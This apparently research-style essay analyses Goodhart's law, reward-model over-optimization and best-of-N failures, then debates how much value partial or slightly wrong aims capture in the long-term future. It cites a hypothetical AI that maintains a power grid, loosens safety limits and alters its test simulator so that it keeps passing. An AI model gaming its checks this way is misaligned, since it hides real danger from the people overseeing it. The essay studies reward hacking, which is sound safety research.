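Extreme plans are harder to judge than ordinary ones because people and machines learn to rate plans from examples, most of which resemble what people have tried before. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) explain how a learned rule can fail on inputs unlike its training data. For example, a model trained to recognise insects in nature photographs may learn to associate foliage with insects, and then fail when an insect appears against an unusual background. Similarly, a rater who has seen only modest plans could overrate or underrate a plan to remake the world by far more than they would a modest one.

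Optimizing one thing can also use up what another needs. Suppose a society has 10 units of resources. It spends $m$ of them on things the proxy measures and the rest on things the proxy ignores, and both matter:

$$V = \sqrt{m(10 - m)}, \qquad U = m$$

At $m = 5$, value and score are both 5 and the error is zero. At $m = 9$, value falls to 3 and the error is 6. At $m = 10$, value is zero and the whole score is error. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, 2020) analyses cases of this kind, where resources are limited and the proxy leaves out part of what people care about.

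### Normal errors that vary in size

We cannot replace independence with the weaker condition that the error has a light tail and averages zero at every level of value. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in a footnote. Let $V$ be normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If $V$ is between −1 and 1, the error is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. Otherwise the error is zero, so the proxy is perfectly accurate about the best and the worst outcomes.

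The footnote gives the average value of the selected outcomes as 0 in the limit. It is actually 1:

1. An outcome with no error passes a threshold $t$ only if $V$ exceeds $t$, which has a probability of roughly $e^{-t^2/2}$.
2. An outcome with a value $v$ between −1 and 1 passes if its error exceeds $t - v$, which has a probability of roughly $e^{-(t-v)^2/8}$. At high thresholds this is far larger, so nearly all the selected outcomes are of this kind.
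3. Among them, an outcome with value $v$ is about $e^{tv/4}$ times as likely to pass as one with value 0. This factor favours higher values more and more strongly as $t$ grows, so the average approaches 1, the top of the range in which the proxy makes errors.

The important point is that the average stays finite. If every outcome had the same normal error, it would grow without limit:

| Threshold | Average $V$, error for every outcome | Average $V$, error only when $V$ is between −1 and 1 |
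|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 0.57 |
| 100 | 20 | 0.96 |

So removing the errors about excellent outcomes makes the result much worse. Without those errors, an excellent outcome can no longer reach a very high score through a large error, but a mediocre one still can, so mediocre outcomes have nearly all the highest scores.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove a related result for bounded value. Suppose the error is normal and its standard deviation $\sigma(v)$ varies smoothly with value, with its largest size at a single level. Hard selection then drives value to that level, whatever it is. The chance that an outcome with value $v$ reaches a high score $t$ is roughly

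$$\exp\left(-\frac{(t - v)^2}{2\sigma(v)^2}\right)$$

Changing $\sigma$ shifts the exponent in proportion to $t^2$, while changing $v$ shifts it only in proportion to $t$. So at high enough scores, even a small difference in the size of the errors outweighs any difference in value.

If errors are largest for the worst outcomes, selecting hard ends up picking those outcomes. Gui and colleagues simulated six cases in which errors shrank as value rose, and in four of them the value of the selected outcomes clearly rose and then fell as selection got harder. One of the failing proxies still had a ranking accuracy of 0.83. They also considered errors proportional to how far value is from zero, which is one way to model the difficulty of judging extreme plans. Selecting hard then picks outcomes at whichever extreme is further from zero, which may be the bad one.

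The differences in error needn't be large. In the earlier example, 1% of outcomes are good ($V = 1$) and the rest are worthless ($V = 0$). When all errors were normal with a standard deviation of 1, a threshold of 10 made the selected outcome good 99.3% of the time. If the standard deviation is 1.25 for worthless outcomes and still 1 for good ones, the chance that the selected outcome is good peaks at 2.9%, at a threshold of about 2.4. It falls back to 1% at a threshold of 5 and to about two in a million at 10.

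### Four grades of Goodhart's law

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extend El-Mhamdi and Hoang's earlier analysis to linked errors and distinguish four grades of failure:

| Grade | Average value of selected outcomes | Correlation between score and value among them |
|---|---|---|
| None | Rises to its maximum | Stays positive |
| Benign | Rises to its maximum | Falls to zero |
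| Weak | Stays below some level short of the maximum | Any |
| Strong | Falls to its minimum | Any |

The "maximum" can be infinite. In these terms, the counterexample above is "weak", and Gui and colleagues' result is "strong" if errors are largest for the worst outcomes.

Majka and El-Mhamdi first take value and error to be jointly normal with covariance $c$. When the threshold is high,

$$E[V \mid U > t] \approx \frac{\sigma_V^2 + c}{\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_X^2 + 2c}\; t$$

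If value is more spread out than error, the numerator is positive for every possible $c$, so expected value grows without limit. This case is benign, even though the correlation among selected outcomes still falls to zero.

A negative covariance raises the expected value at a given high score. With $\sigma_V = 1$ and $\sigma_X = 0.5$, each extra point of score adds 0.68 to expected value if $c$ is 0.4 and 1.33 if $c$ is −0.4. When a proxy tends to underrate good outcomes, an outcome has to be better to get a high score. But such a proxy also gives fewer high scores. If the optimizer keeps the top one in a million outcomes by score, their average value is about 4.8 with the positive covariance and 4.4 with the negative one.

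If the error is more spread out than value, a strong enough negative covariance reverses the result. With $\sigma_V = 1$, $\sigma_X = 2$ and $c = -1.5$, each extra point of score lowers expected value by a quarter of a point, without limit. Anyone who tested this proxy would notice the problem, because its correlation with value is negative across all outcomes. In the jointly normal case, the relation between score and value has the same direction at all scores. The failure in the earlier counterexample is harder to detect because that proxy has a correlation of 0.52 with value overall and fails only at high scores.

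Their other case has a heavy-tailed error. Value is exponential with mean 1, and the largest errors mostly affect nearly worthless outcomes:

$$\Pr(X > x \mid V = v) = e^{-v(x^a - 1)} \quad \text{for } x \ge 1$$

Averaged over all values of $V$, the error has a Pareto distribution with index $a$. Among outcomes whose error exceeds $x$, value is exponential with a mean of only $x^{-a}$. Nearly all very high scores come from error, so

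$$E[V \mid U > t] \approx t^{-a}$$

Expected value falls to zero, its minimum, which makes this the strong grade. At a threshold of 100, the average drops from 1 before selection to about 0.0001 if the index is 2 and 0.000001 if it is 3.

The average value falls faster when the tail is lighter. Majka and El-Mhamdi present this as a refinement of the usual view that heavier tails are worse, but the result depends on comparing cases at the same threshold. The share of outcomes that pass the threshold is also about $t^{-a}$, so if the optimizer keeps the top one in a million, the average value is about one millionth whatever the tail index. The harm comes from the link between large errors and low value, and the example gives no reason to prefer heavy-tailed errors.

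### When good outcomes are rare

Value and error can be linked just because value and the score both have a maximum. Suppose a good outcome with value 1 and a worthless one with value 0 both receive the top score of 1. The error is then 0 for the good outcome and 1 for the worthless one, and selection succeeds only if the proxy contains enough information to tell them apart.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information that takes. A designer gives an AI system a fixed objective, and the system, which knows its environment well, does whatever scores highest. True reward, their term for value, lies between −1 and 1. Most outcomes have a reward close to 0 and few are good. Random behaviour is fairly safe, because a system that knows nothing about the world can't change it much. But a capable system with an objective unrelated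 to the true one would rearrange the world arbitrarily and end up with a reward near 0. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold set between that level and the reward from random behaviour.

One of its examples is an AI system that maintains a power grid's software and gets rewards for avoiding outages and passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the system could reduce outages by loosening the safety limits that trigger these shutdowns. It could then alter the simulator to keep passing the tests, leaving the grid exposed to a catastrophic blackout.

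The main theorem sets a minimum for $I$, the number of bits of information that the proxy must contain about the true reward:

$$I \ge \frac{1}{p}\left[s \log_2 \frac{s}{b} + (1-s)\log_2\frac{1-s}{1-b}\right]$$

Here $s$ is the safety threshold. The baseline $b$ is the average reward from optimizing the best objective that contains no information about the true one, plus half the standard deviation of that reward. Each outcome has some chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried. Attainability, $p$, is the highest of these chances across all outcomes.

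Suppose the threshold is 0.5, the baseline is 0.001 and attainability is one in a million. The bracketed term is then 3.98 bits, and the proxy needs at least about 4 million bits. The designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be attainable, so the objective has to pick out roughly a million safe ones, at about 4 bits each.

Four million bits is half a megabyte, less than many phone photos. A judgement about which of two outcomes is better supplies at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 4 million judgements, which is a lot but not impossible. The paper's conclusion that a safe objective needs a prohibitive amount of information therefore depends on much more extreme numbers. With the same threshold and baseline, an attainability of $10^{-18}$ would require about 500,000 terabytes.

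Marklund and colleagues suggest that, for a coding agent, specifying one outcome (a full record of future prompts, data and logs) might take terabytes, and that a sufficient contingency plan might list millions or billions of outcomes. But the bracket reflects how hard it is to find some safe outcome, and a designer who only needs a safe one doesn't have to describe it exactly. The baseline would have to be around $2^{-1.6 \times 10^{13}}$ for the bracket to reach one terabyte at the same threshold.

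The theorem also assumes that rewards are independent across outcomes, so learning that one outcome is good gives no information about another that differs by a single log entry. Marklund and colleagues recognise this limitation and prove a version in which outcomes fall into known groups, with the same reward for every outcome in a group. They argue that attainability, which now applies to whole groups, may be no higher than for single outcomes, because similar outcomes are likely to be attainable in the same environments.

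This is doubtful for broad groups. Any exact sequence of logs is possible in very few environments, but a capable agent could presumably keep a power grid running in most environments. If one group had an attainability of 1/10, the minimum would be only about 40 bits. The theorem gives only a lower bound, so 40 bits might not be enough, but the theorem would no longer be a reason for pessimism.

A poor proxy can still help if the agent optimizes it only a little. Marklund and colleagues show that, however few bits the designer supplies, some proxy and some limited strength of optimization do better than the best uninformed behaviour. This result requires a KL penalty that keeps the agent close to that behaviour, and some of the best uninformed policies must be better than others in the actual environment. The result, which they call "Goldilocks' Law", establishes that a useful strength of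 optimization exists, but not how to find it or how large the benefit is. They also suggest updating the objective as the system acts, which the main theorem assumes does not happen.

### What tests of reward models have found

In 2023, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton published the best-known measurements of over-optimization. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human preferences and trained proxy models on its judgements. As they optimized a language model against a proxy, the gold score rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, then declined.

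A heavy-tailed error could explain the decline, so in 2024 Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of two small reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The smaller model's scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens looked roughly normal. The larger model's scores for 16,000 texts written by a language model also looked roughly normal, but its scores for random strings were harder to classify. The researchers also searched for inputs with extreme scores. Using the best input they found in 1% of cases would have raised the average score by only about 0.03, at a KL divergence of about 13, whereas a heavy tail should have allowed large gains at a small divergence.

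These results suggest that the errors are light-tailed. If they were also independent of value, over-optimization would be ruled out. Kwa and colleagues therefore proposed that the decline occurs because errors and value are dependent, though they acknowledged that better searches might find heavy tails or that OpenAI's own reward models might have had them. Both models are small and now old, but newer measurements support their explanation.

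Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) provide the most direct evidence in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*. They used six reward models to score answers to mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check, with 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and language model. Correct answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more, as in the example of good and worthless outcomes. In some settings, accuracy fell as the reward model chose from more answers.

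If both sets of scores are normal, the best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one when the number of answers is roughly

$$n^* = e^{(d/k)^2/2}$$

Here the mean score is higher by $d$ for correct answers, and the standard deviation is larger by $k$ for wrong ones. Suppose the means differ by 1 and the standard deviation for correct answers is 1. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.5, $n^*$ is about 7. At 1.25 it is about 3,000. At 1.1 it is about $5 \times 10^{21}$, which is more answers than anyone could generate, so the link between error and value would never matter in practice.

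Gui and colleagues found failures less often. They tested 13 reward models on five tasks, choosing from up to 32 answers to each question. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top-scoring eighth of the answers was no worse than average. The six exceptions all involved writing code. For three of the reward models, including Nemotron-340B, choosing the highest-scoring of 32 programs was 8 to 17 percentage points worse than choosing at random. One of the three was Starling-7B, from the same family as the larger model in the 2024 tests. So neither light-tailed scores nor a large reward model guaranteed good selection on the coding tasks.

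These failure rates aren't directly comparable, because 32 answers are too few to show much about the extreme tail. A defect confined to the top thousandth of scores has little effect until someone chooses from hundreds of answers or more.

Proxies other than separate reward models also have this problem. Methods that train directly on people's preferences degrade in a similar way, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026). *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* reports a case in which changing a prompt raised a measure of how well a model's explanations matched the desired ones from 23.1% to 80.0%. The gain came from imitating wording, and the model became no more precise at identifying defects.

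More data lets developers optimize harder, but the gains come slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that with $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the gain in true reward is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K, \log(1 + 2qM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of true reward and $q$ is the fraction of possible responses relevant to a given prompt. They assume that true reward is normal and independent across responses. If the gain is proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only about 40%.

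In the experiments, a 70-billion-parameter model supplied the true rewards, and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from its comparisons. A linear function of $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 95% to 99% of the variation in the best gain each proxy achieved. For the smallest proxies, a function of $\log M$ fitted about equally well, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the square root.

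Both the Aouad and Marklund models limit what a system can achieve by the information it has, but Aouad and colleagues reach a much milder conclusion. In the Aouad model, a response that the data give no information about has average reward, so a lack of information only stops further improvement. In the Marklund model, an outcome chosen without information is usually far worse than the present situation. A system that chooses among ordinary answers to a question seems closer to the Aouad model, while one that can rearrange the world may be closer to the Marklund model.

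None of these measurements shows that current reward models have heavy-tailed errors. Zhang and colleagues imposed heavy tails on reward scores to test their Rényi penalties, which kept proxy and gold rewards in better agreement than a KL penalty did. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, estimate the tail separately for each prompt and select more cautiously when it is heavy. But their scores have a fixed maximum, and they call a tail heavy when many responses score close to that maximum, so their results aren't evidence about whether errors follow a power law.

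Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can know in advance where optimization turns harmful, and that general-purpose AI therefore needs a firm limit on optimization. This is too pessimistic for tasks with checkable answers. Gui and colleagues used half of their labelled data to choose a limit on the number of answers and the other half to test it. In the six bad combinations, the limit raised accuracy by about 9 percentage points compared with always choosing from 32 answers. Yano and colleagues estimate a stopping point from the scores alone, by assuming that the scores come from two overlapping normal distributions. Stopping there improved accuracy on problems where over-optimization occurred. There is no evidence that either method works beyond the range its users can test, and Gui and colleagues warn against extrapolating a rising curve past the number of answers available.

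## How much value a partial share or a slightly wrong aim captures

A society that limits how hard it optimizes, or aims at something slightly wrong, will fall short of the best feasible future. Depending on the value function, it may lose almost none of that future's value or almost all of it.

### Shares of resources

Suppose a civilisation devotes a share $s$ of the resources within reach to valuable ends, at an average efficiency $e$ relative to the best use, and leaves the rest idle. On a linear view and on a simple bounded one, it achieves these fractions of the best feasible value:

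$$\text{Linear: } V = s\,e \qquad\qquad \text{Bounded: } V = 1 - \exp(-k\,s\,e)$$

A larger $k$ means a lower limit. If $k$ is $10^{22}$, the best use of one of the $10^{22}$ reachable star systems brings value 63% of the way to the limit. If $k$ is 1,000, getting that far takes the best use of a thousandth of them. The table also includes a logarithmic function, $\log(1 + 10^{22}\,s\,e)$, scaled so that the best feasible future again has value 1.

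| Use of resources | Linear | Logarithmic | Bounded, $k = 10^{22}$ | Bounded, $k = 1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of everything, best use | 0.5 | 0.99 | almost exactly 1 | almost exactly 1 |
| Everything, a thousandth as efficient | 0.001 | 0.86 | almost exactly 1 | 0.63 |
| 1% of everything, a thousandth as efficient | 0.00001 | 0.77 | almost exactly 1 | 0.01 |
| One galaxy, best use | $5 \times 10^{-11}$ | 0.53 | almost exactly 1 | $5 \times 10^{-8}$ |
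| One star system, best use | $10^{-22}$ | 0.014 | 0.63 | $10^{-19}$ |

With the low limit, a civilisation can waste nearly everything and still achieve close to the best possible outcome. On every function here, value depends only on the share of the cosmos used multiplied by the efficiency with which it is used, so using 1% of the cosmos perfectly is as good as using all of it at 1% efficiency.

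The results change if some resources produce bads. Suppose 1% of them produce bads as intense as the goods from the best use, and the other 99% produce goods. The low limits in the next table use $k = 10^{22}$, with a matching limit on badness except in the last row.

| View | Goods at full efficiency | Goods a thousandth as efficient |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.98 | −0.009 |
| Low limits, bads subtracted from goods first | almost exactly 1 | almost exactly −1 |
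| Low limits, goods and bads valued separately | about 0 | about 0 |
| Upper limit only, goods and bads valued separately | $-10^{20}$ | $-10^{20}$ |

In the right-hand column, even linear value is negative. If people make ordinary good things inefficiently and terrible things efficiently, a small share of terrible things outweighs the rest.

### Fussy and easygoing views

Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* calls a moral view easygoing if a wide range of futures are close to the best on that view, and fussy if only a narrow range are. A "mostly-great" future has more than half the value of a best feasible one, and a "near-best" future, or eutopia, has more than 90%. A view counts as fussy if the chance of a mostly-great future, given survival, is below about 1%.

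MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that most plausible views are fussy, for different reasons:

- On linear views, a civilisation has to use most of the accessible resources and put them to almost exactly the best use.
- If value has a limit that applies to the whole universe, humanity's contribution is so small that value is still nearly linear. The same is true of a very high limit on the difference humanity makes.
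- If the limit on that difference is low but goods and bads count separately, a trace of bads ruins the future.

That leaves one type of easygoing view, which puts a low limit on the difference humanity makes and subtracts bads from goods before applying that limit. MacAskill and Moorhouse find this view implausible because it violates stochastic dominance, lets a single star system decisively change an outcome's value, and may favour extinction.

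Their survey leaves out some easygoing views because it sets aside functions that have diminishing returns but no limit, on the grounds that these are both less plausible and fussier than bounded ones. But the logarithmic function is far more easygoing than the bounded function with $k = 1{,}000$, since it gives a single well-used galaxy more than half of the best feasible value. (The square root is much fussier, since half of the value requires a quarter of the best feasible amount of good.) There are reasons to doubt a logarithmic view, though they don't make it fussy. It is still fanatical, and it has to apply to the difference humanity makes, because a large background amount of good would make the function nearly linear.

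A view that values goods and bads separately can be easygoing about small civilisations but fussy about large ones. Suppose each star system in a civilisation contains one common-sense utopia's worth of good and a millionth as much bad. If we apply the value function $W/(1+|W|)$ to the goods and bads separately, a civilisation of a thousand star systems has a value of 0.998. At a million star systems the value falls to 0.5, and at $10^{22}$ it is almost zero. This view is hard to believe, since every added star system is overwhelmingly good.

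The case against linear views depends on whether the best uses of resources are vastly better than other likely uses. Nobody knows whether they are, and MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic. If ordinary uses were 70% as efficient as the best, a civilisation that put 80% of the accessible resources to such uses would achieve 56% of the best feasible value. Linear views would then be fussy only if surviving civilisations rarely settled most of the accessible universe.

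All of this assumes that a moral view ranks any two gambles against each other, which MacAskill and Moorhouse call a very substantive assumption. They also think that most people today probably don't rank futures in a way that a value function could represent. Suppose someone uses one value function for bliss and another for wisdom, and ranks one gamble above another only when both functions do. A universe full of bliss without wisdom scores 1 on the first function and 0 on the second. A coin flip between extinction and a future that scores 0.9 on both has an expected value of 0.45 on each. The two functions disagree about which option is better, so the blissful universe is neither better nor worse than the flip on this person's view.

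A view that ranks outcomes incompletely looks fussy because it counts few futures as mostly great. But it also counts fewer futures as falling short, because it gives no verdict on many of them. So incomplete rankings don't support the idea that a great future is easy to reach, but they do weaken the claim that almost all futures miss most of the value.

### Is value fragile?

If value is linear, it matters a lot how much value a slightly wrong aim achieves. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), an essay about the goals of future AI systems, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a future would contain almost nothing of worth unless it was shaped by goals that inherited human morality reliably and in detail.

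The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses three of Yudkowsky's examples. Beings without boredom might replay one perfect experience forever. Beings who don't care about contact with reality might spend their lives in experience machines. And if the goal leaves out consciousness, the future might be full of apparent flourishing that nobody experiences. Yudkowsky claimed that more than one such change could destroy all value, not that every one would. Carlsmith reports the researcher Katja Grace's reply that these are rather specific ways of being slightly wrong.

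Her point matters because each example removes something entirely. Take Forethought's model in which value is the product of five factors, and suppose that a society sets the level of each factor by the share of resources it spends on it. The best plan is to spend a fifth on each. Other plans achieve these fractions of the maximum:

| Spending on the five factors | Product | Fifth root of the product |
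|---|---|---|
| 30%, 25%, 20%, 15%, 10% | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| 1% on one, the rest shared equally | 0.12 | 0.65 |
| 0.01% on one, the rest shared equally | 0.001 | 0.26 |
| Nothing on one, the rest shared equally | 0 | 0 |

A society that gets all the weights somewhat wrong keeps most of the value. If value is the fifth root of the product of the five factors' shares, a society that undervalues one factor twentyfold still keeps nearly two thirds of it. The society loses everything only if it leaves a factor out, and that result assumes the factors can't replace each other. If value were instead the sum of the square roots of the shares, leaving one factor out would lose only 11% of it.

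People may also produce some of a good without aiming at it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives the examples of knowledge and feats of engineering, which may be valuable in themselves and which almost any ambitious plan requires. But someone who wants books only to be well read will own far fewer than someone who wants as many books as possible. If a by-product is worth 1% of the budget, the second row of the table applies, and the outcome is tolerable or poor depending on the function.

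Another argument for fragility, which doesn't require a missing factor, treats a slightly wrong goal as a proxy for the right one. Selecting hard for the proxy may then do no better than picking at random. Carlsmith notes that this argument isn't conclusive, since someone has to explain when and why the two goals diverge, and hard selection is sometimes harmless, as the theorems about proxies show.

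Carlsmith also objects that the argument as usually stated puts no lower bound on how different two goals must be, so it would apply between people as well as between people and machines. Some of Carlsmith's own friends would be happy with endlessly repeated bliss or with experience machines. Two classical utilitarians might settle on slightly different conceptions of perfect pleasure, and each would then regard the other's ideal universe as nearly worthless. Taken to its limit, the argument would imply that nobody can trust anyone else with the future, or even their own later self after a change of heart. Carlsmith doesn't accept this, and thinks many people would do far better than an AI that fills the universe with paperclips.

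That judgement is plausible for people who would leave others free to live as they like, but less plausible for someone who would convert every galaxy to a single purpose. Two slightly different ideals may both be excellent by common-sense standards, yet one may be a thousand times as efficient as the other.

### Dividing the universe and trading

No single aim has to control everything. Suppose ten groups each receive a tenth of the accessible resources, and only one puts them to the best use. If the others' uses are a thousandth as valuable, linear value comes to

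$$0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.001 = 0.1009$$

The future then achieves about a tenth of the value it could. If one of the ten groups, chosen at random, controlled everything, expected value would be the same. On a linear view, dividing resources doesn't by itself raise expected value, but it replaces a gamble with a guarantee. On a low-limit view, it can raise expected value a lot. If the other nine groups' uses are worthless but harmless, a tenth of the universe is enough for nearly all the value, whereas giving everything to a random group would leave only a 10% chance of achieving it.

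Trade can improve on the original shares when people want different things. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a society in which most people are content with a common-sense utopia and a small minority are total utilitarians. The majority takes the Milky Way and the minority takes the other galaxies. Both get almost everything they want, since the utilitarians give up only about one galaxy in 20 billion. Without trade, utilitarians who started with claims to 1% of the galaxies would have achieved only 1% of the value they thought the future could hold.

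Groups might also trade because they differ over which star systems they want, how soon they want them, or how much risk they will accept. Or they could agree on a hybrid good, as when people who value only bliss and people who value mainly wisdom create beings who are both blissful and wise. If two groups each have half the resources, both do better with a hybrid than with a split as long as each group considers the hybrid more than half as efficient as its own best use of resources.

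Trade fails for most pairs of linear views if each group wants one very particular arrangement of matter. A hybrid might then be only a thousandth as efficient by either standard, so each group does better by keeping its half of the resources. Similar values can even make trade harder. Two people who both care about worship but follow different gods have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

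So if the correct view is linear, its prospects depend heavily on its share among all linear views. Selfish people can have linear preferences too, for example if they want to own as many galaxies as possible. MacAskill and Moorhouse roughly guess that if one person in $N$ has altruistic preferences when the bargaining takes place, altruists make up about $10/N$ of the people with linear preferences. With one altruist in a thousand, that would be 1%.

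The timing of a bargain also matters. People who bargained today might be satisfied with goods they soon have enough of. Once they are extremely rich, they may care mostly about things they can never have enough of, which would make them much harder to buy out.

### Threats and other obstacles

Bargaining also creates opportunities for extortion. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, Alice can threaten to mistreat them unless Bob hands over resources. Bob loses whether he gives in or refuses, and Alice has a reason to threaten whatever he would find worst.

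Suppose groups spend a fraction $t$ of all resources on carrying out threats, each unit of which is $w$ times as bad as the best use is good. If the rest has an average efficiency of $e$, linear value is

$$V = (1-t)\,e - t\,w$$

Forethought considers a case where 1% of resources go to executed threats ($t = 1\%$). If bads and goods weigh equally, the worst possible threats lower value by only two percentage points, from 1 to 0.98. If bads weigh a hundred times as much, the future is worse than extinction. The 0.98 figure assumes that everyone else uses resources almost perfectly. If the average efficiency of the other 99% is below about 1%, the total is negative even with equal weights. When efficiency is heavy-tailed, trade is most useful to those who want the best uses, but executed threats are also most damaging.

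If some threats are carried out, MacAskill and Moorhouse think a mostly-great future is likely only if value has an upper limit, bads offset goods directly, and bads don't weigh very heavily. If people could reliably prevent such threats, bargaining would probably produce a mostly-great future on the bounded views, but not on the linear ones. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that every group would accept a legal system that ruled out threats, and point out that existing laws against blackmail don't cover every way of making the world worse by someone's standards.

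Trade may also never begin. If a few people hold all the power, there may be nobody among them to bargain for the correct view. A majority could ban something that it considers pointless but that a minority values above everything else.

In a 2026 comment on *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a reader worried that lasting rivalry would bring war, threats and competition that uses up the resources at stake. The reader proposed that the United States and China instead build a single superintelligent AI aligned to "the good". That would remove the rivals, but it would also devote every galaxy to one aim. If value has a low upper limit, this gives up the main benefit of dividing the universe.

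### Dichotomy

These intermediate outcomes bear on Bostrom's Maxipok principle, which is to "maximise the probability of an OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that the principle needs an assumption it calls Dichotomy, which says that whatever we do, nearly all the probability lies on futures whose value is close either to zero or to some high value. If so, the only important way to improve the future is to move probability from the low-value futures to the high-value ones.

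To test Maxipok, MacAskill and Assadi split the benefit of an action into two parts. Let $P$ be the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe and $K$ the expected value of the future if we do, with subscript 0 for doing nothing useful and 1 for the action. Measuring value from the level of a catastrophe, the benefit is

$$(P_1 - P_0)\,K_0 + P_1\,(K_1 - K_0)$$

Under Maxipok, only the first part counts. In their example, a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1% to zero, but its authoritarian rule would make the future 5% less valuable at all times. With $K_0$ set to 1, the first part is $+0.01$ and the second is $-0.05$. Following Maxipok would mean choosing the government, even though it makes things worse overall.

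One defence of Dichotomy is that any civilisation above some moral threshold will eventually converge on a near-best form. But an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or avoid learning it. Growing wealth wouldn't guarantee convergence either, because people who run out of selfish uses for their money may spend the rest on ever more temples to their god.

A low upper limit on value offers a second defence. It has to be low enough that most surviving civilisations come close to it, but high enough that the world isn't close to it already, since otherwise there would be little to gain from survival. Even then, if badness has no limit, groups that produce bad things could make the future anything from fairly good to terrible.

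The third defence is that the best uses of resources are vastly better than the rest, so only a future devoted to them has much value. The division of resources among groups is a strong objection to this defence. If value is linear in resources and the groups that want the best use control 3%, 30% or 70% of the galaxies, the future has roughly 0.03, 0.3 or 0.7 of the maximum value, so futures don't fall into two clusters with a gap between them. The objection is weaker if one group is likely to take everything.

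MacAskill and Assadi add that, under uncertainty, averaging a two-cluster distribution with a spread-out one gives a distribution that isn't neatly divided. But they acknowledge that if the best futures are far more valuable on the hypothesis that supports Dichotomy, that hypothesis dominates the average. On some ways of comparing value between moral views, this is true of the third defence, but the same comparisons give still more weight to ever more extreme versions of it.

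Someone could defend Maxipok without Dichotomy by arguing that the effects of everything except extinction fade in the long run. That would support preventing extinction, but not preventing the other disasters that count as existential catastrophes, such as a permanent dictatorship. MacAskill and Assadi also doubt that all these other effects would fade. Advanced AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely, and the first settlers of a star system might be able to hold it against much stronger attackers. They think some such arrangement is at least as likely to become permanent this century as humanity is to go extinct.

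Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of survival, and survivors would devote 10% of resources to the best use and the rest to nearly worthless ones. On a linear view, raising the chance of survival by one percentage point adds $0.01 \times 0.1 = 0.001$ to expected value. Raising the share devoted to the best use by one percentage point adds $0.8 \times 0.01 = 0.008$, eight times as much. On a low-limit view, ignoring bads, the extra chance of survival adds about 0.01 and the extra share adds almost nothing. This comparison leaves out how hard each percentage point is to gain.

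If a single group would control everything, raising the chance that it wants the best use by one percentage point also adds 0.008. The future would then be dichotomous, but Maxipok would also recommend raising that chance, because a future under the wrong group would count as an existential catastrophe. Rejecting Dichotomy therefore matters most for work that shifts shares by small amounts, which Maxipok does not recommend because such work prevents no catastrophe.
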